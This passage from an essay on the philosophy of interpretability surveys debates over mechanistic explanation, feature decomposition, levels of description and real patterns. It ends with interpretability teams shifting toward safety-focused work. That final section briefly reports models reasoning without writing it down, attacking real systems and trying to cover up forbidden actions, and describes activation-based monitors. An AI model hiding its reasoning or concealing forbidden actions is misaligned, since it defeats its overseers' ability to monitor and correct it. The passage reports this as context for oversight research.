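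Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, illustrate the fault with a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. Some places passed the test by chance because the analysis tested a very large number of them without correcting for how many.

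Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives, instead of presenting it as a direct observation of the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, do think that networks contain explanations for researchers to extract. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

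- Model-level: it explains the network, not the larger system that picks tokens or gives the network tools to use. The selection fault in Claude's servers is outside the definition, because it happened after the last layer.
- Ontic: it refers to things that exist in the network, not to convenient idealisations.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process from input to output without gaps. A correlation doesn't qualify, and nor does a general law or a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood".
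- Falsifiable: some test could show that it is wrong.

Under these conditions, explaining GPT-4's letter-counting errors by its training objective isn't mechanistic. The explanation helps predict when GPT-4 will miscount, but it leaves out how GPT-4 counts. The helix account of addition in GPT-J only partly meets the third condition because Kantamneni and Tegmark had to infer the step that combines the two numbers.

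According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a network that handles new cases well must have learned regularities in its training data, and structure forms inside it as it learns them. They use the term "ur-explanation" for an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure. A researcher's explanation is more faithful the more closely the values it gives for each layer match the network's activations there. Matching the outputs is not enough, because a program that adds digit by digit might agree with Llama on every sum even though nothing on Llama's circles corresponds to the 1s that the program carries.

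The dead salmon finding, that interpretability methods can produce plausible results even on untrained networks, means that researchers can't take plausibility as a sign that they have extracted anything. It doesn't refute this view, because an untrained network has no learned structure and a good method would find none in it.

It is harder to settle whether each network has just one such explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in an appendix to a longer version of their paper. If the explanation is simply the computation the network runs, there is only one, but it is the complete record of weights and activations, which contains no generalisations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want something shorter that helps people understand. Several shorter explanations may fit equally well, as they did for the tiny "exclusive or" network, which had tens of thousands of readings. Comparing a short explanation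 with activations also requires a translation between them, and Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted translation can make any algorithm for the task match.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts they already have and on whether they want to make rough changes to a model or guarantee that it is safe. They also cite a saying that people always interpret a network at a given scale of precision. This is compatible with a network having its own explanation if its structure is fixed and only the summaries of it vary. But then people extract only a summary, so a claim to have extracted the network's own explanation is too strong.

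They also openly assume what they call the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

### One decomposition or several

Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that interpretability researchers often write of finding a network's "true" features or carving it at its joints, whereas biologists divide an animal into organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. Philosophers call this explanatory pluralism. On this view, a way of dividing up a network is good if it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and different ways can be good for different purposes.

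On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for researchers who want a single correct list of features. For Williams and colleagues, a small dictionary and a large one may suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know why a model leaves brackets open needs the large one, because it has a separate feature for brackets.

The view is attractive, but some divisions may still be better than others for every purpose. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an October 2026 essay that a network's neurons are already its natural parts. Most researchers had rejected this idea because so many neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated things have to share neurons.

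In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames uninterpretable neurons on ordinary design problems instead. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He then trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

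He thinks many of the remaining mixtures arise when a neuron's role expands in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The result looks arbitrary unless one has watched it develop.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The figures for Qwen come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as a single job. If they hold up, they will weaken the case for training a second network to find features, and a pluralist would have to accept that one way of dividing a layer is closer than others to how the network works.

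Cammarata's evidence bears on how to choose parts at one level, so it would not show that neurons are the only level worth describing. For example, 28 neurons do much of Llama's addition. Each could have a label, such as "active when the sum is even", but the labels don't explain how the neurons' outputs combine to produce the answer. In Craver's terms, the neurons are parts and the group is a mechanism one level up. The pluralists' best examples, such as organs and cells, also come from different levels.

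### Choosing a level by experiment

If a network has several levels of mechanism, researchers need a way to choose among them. Williams and colleagues hold that the choice depends largely on the researcher's purposes. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of level as a hypothesis that experiments can support or undermine. They set out six principles, numbered 0 to 5, and argue for them partly from the history of neuroscience.

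| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| 0. What researchers find depends on how they measure | Copying activations between prompts can give different results with a different way of corrupting the prompt |
| 1. Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis | In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of the task after excluding the neurons that responded to them selectively |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information that the system uses | Many visual areas of the human brain carry information about what kind of thing someone sees, but only some predict how the person will categorise it |
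| 3. Separate having an effect from having a particular role | Silencing part of a finch's brain stops its song partly by disturbing other regions |
| 4. Separate the roles of parts from their organisation | Each half of a mouse's brain can restore a plan in the other |
| 5. Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the object of explanation | An algorithm persists while the heads that carry it out change |

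The fourth principle is the closest to Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition, and the mouse experiment shows what it adds. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain are active in a pattern that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. It took both results to show that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and that the connection between them lets one side restore the other.

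Researchers could study how attention heads compensate for each other by disabling them singly and in pairs. A head that seems unimportant when disabled alone might be one of two that can each perform the same function.

Principle 1 also bears on whether networks have a symbolic level. Under this principle, researchers can't accept symbols as the right objects just because a symbolic model fits, or reject them just because single neurons don't match them. They also have to look at the levels above and below. McCoy and colleagues tested rival hypotheses within one level when they compared sets of roles for GPT-OSS. Principle 1 would also require comparing the best set with a purely geometric description of the same activations.

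The search for invariants is the weak point, because researchers who always chose the level that stays the same across networks would end up describing the task instead of the mechanism. The more abstract a description is, the more networks it fits, and "it adds the two numbers" is true of every network that adds correctly. Li and Webb's small transformer illustrates the risk, since it learned the same pattern task as a large language model but carried out part of it differently. Hu and colleagues lessen this problem by allowing that several levels may each capture part of a mechanism. However, they don't say how much weight to give stability when choosing a level, or how much detail a researcher may give up to get it.

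### Explanations that don't describe mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should study networks from the top down, starting with representations that are spread across the network and stand for whole concepts, rather than with small components. They doubted that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote this as an example of a wider pessimism. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved that problem long ago.

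Hinton's argument shows that people failed to think of the rules in advance, but not that they couldn't understand them once a network had found them. Nobody programmed Llama to add using circles, yet a few sentences are enough to describe how it does so. But Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that something compressible isn't necessarily short, since a model's learned structure could be a thousand times more compact than its weights and still fill many books.

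The charge that mechanistic work is reductionist is weaker. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that a mechanistic approach doesn't have to treat lower levels as more real. A direction for honesty that is spread across a whole layer can be part of a mechanism. Finding it and using it to steer the model doesn't show how the network computes it or what later layers do with it, so the top-down approach can provide parts of a mechanistic explanation without completing one.

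Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, look for explanations in training instead. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would describe how a network's weights move during training, as physics describes how forces move objects. It would mostly describe averages and totals. Their evidence includes simple laws, such as those that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data. They also cite idealised networks that researchers can solve exactly, and limits, such as infinite width, in which the mathematics becomes simpler.

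Despite its name, learning mechanics is not mechanistic in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because it explains by general laws rather than by a causal chain. A law about training might explain why networks trained on varied data come to treat all tokens alike, but not how one network adds 36 and 59, just as the gas laws don't give the path of any one molecule. Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to support the other. They also expect their theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. Researchers have tested causal abstraction most thoroughly on networks of this kind, so for now the two approaches have their firmest results about different systems.

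### Real patterns and the algorithms behind them

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald reject the pessimism but also doubt that linguistic theory needs a matching mechanism. They borrow Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Roughly, a pattern is real if someone who notices it can predict a system with much less information than a full description would take. For example, a person can believe the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it. Probably nothing in the brain consistently corresponds to that belief, but it still helps us predict what the person will say. Futrell and Mahowald think the structures linguists describe are real in the same way, in both people and language models, even if no circuit in either encodes them exactly.

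Futrell and Mahowald describe language as having a neat theory on top of messy machinery. Two philosophers, Nefdt and Ladyman, objected that this reverses Dennett's best-known illustration, the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off by a very simple rule and complicated shapes appear to move across the grid. There, the simple theory is at the bottom and the complex patterns are above it. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison, because the brain activity beneath a belief is also notoriously complex. The answer seems fair, since a pattern's usefulness for prediction doesn't depend on whether the level below is simple.

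The philosopher Raphaël Millière was sympathetic to their view but thought they understated the value of mechanistic work, which can show which algorithm a model uses for a linguistic task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a supporting case. Marks and colleagues studied how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects when other words come between them, as in "The keys that the man lost are here". Early layers detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Other components detect the start of the distracting clause and move the information about the subject to the end of that clause, where the final layers use it to choose the verb form. Subject-verb agreement is a real pattern in the model's output, and this finding explains how the model produces it.

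The added detail matters when different algorithms produce the same pattern on familiar sentences. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a model could move the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give "Will the dog bark?" But for "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Futrell and Mahowald mention recurrent networks that learned a rule based on word order, and a later study in which networks trained on the same data with a different objective learned the rule based on grammatical structure.

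Here a well-chosen sentence is enough to tell the rules apart. Williams and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should not treat behaviour and mechanism as opposed, because unusual errors and breakdowns can reveal an algorithm. Millière's point is strongest when two algorithms give the same output for every input, like the two logical formulas that researchers could tell apart only by intervening on GPT-2 Small.

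Futrell and Mahowald accept that mechanistic work can do this, but they expect less tidy answers than Millière does. They note that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there, and that brains don't contain exact, lossless circuits for grammar either. They think linguists may have to get used to the idea that whether a system uses a particular algorithm can be a matter of degree.

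A real pattern can therefore be symbolic in a weaker sense than Fodor and Pylyshyn meant. Grammar could be the best short description of what a model writes even if no state inside the model had constituents. McCoy and colleagues found a pattern of fillers and roles in the activations themselves and used it to change the answers, which supports a stronger claim.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

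Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued the most ambitious version of the mechanistic programme. Its main aim was to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. In December 2026 the team announced that this was no longer its focus. It now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

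Some of the reasons concern urgency. Developers have mostly checked models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation led to its decision.

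Lindsey also gives the reason that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving tractable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such translations to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, those agents did better than agents without them. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

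Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues describe the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well.

These decisions bear most directly on explanatory optimism. Two well-staffed teams with full access to their own companies' models have stopped making complete explanations their main goal, which is evidence that such explanations are hard to get with current methods. It is much weaker evidence that they don't exist or that people couldn't understand them, because a team under time pressure would reasonably put off a project that might take decades. Cammarata looked at the same field two months earlier and concluded that the outlook for understanding whole networks was better than he had feared.

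The change fits the pluralism of Williams and colleagues, since Anthropic's team now chooses its level of description based on what it needs to find out. It also gives Hendrycks and Hiscott part of what they asked for, though they argued that complete explanations may be impossible, while much of Lindsey's argument is that safety work can't wait for them. The change doesn't affect Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition, which describes what a mechanistic explanation is without implying that we can find one for every system.

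The new work will still sometimes need mechanisms. An investigator who asks what drove a decision wants to know what the model would have done in a different situation, and translated activations have so far been a poor guide to that. Finding out requires knowing what role the information played, at least in that decision.
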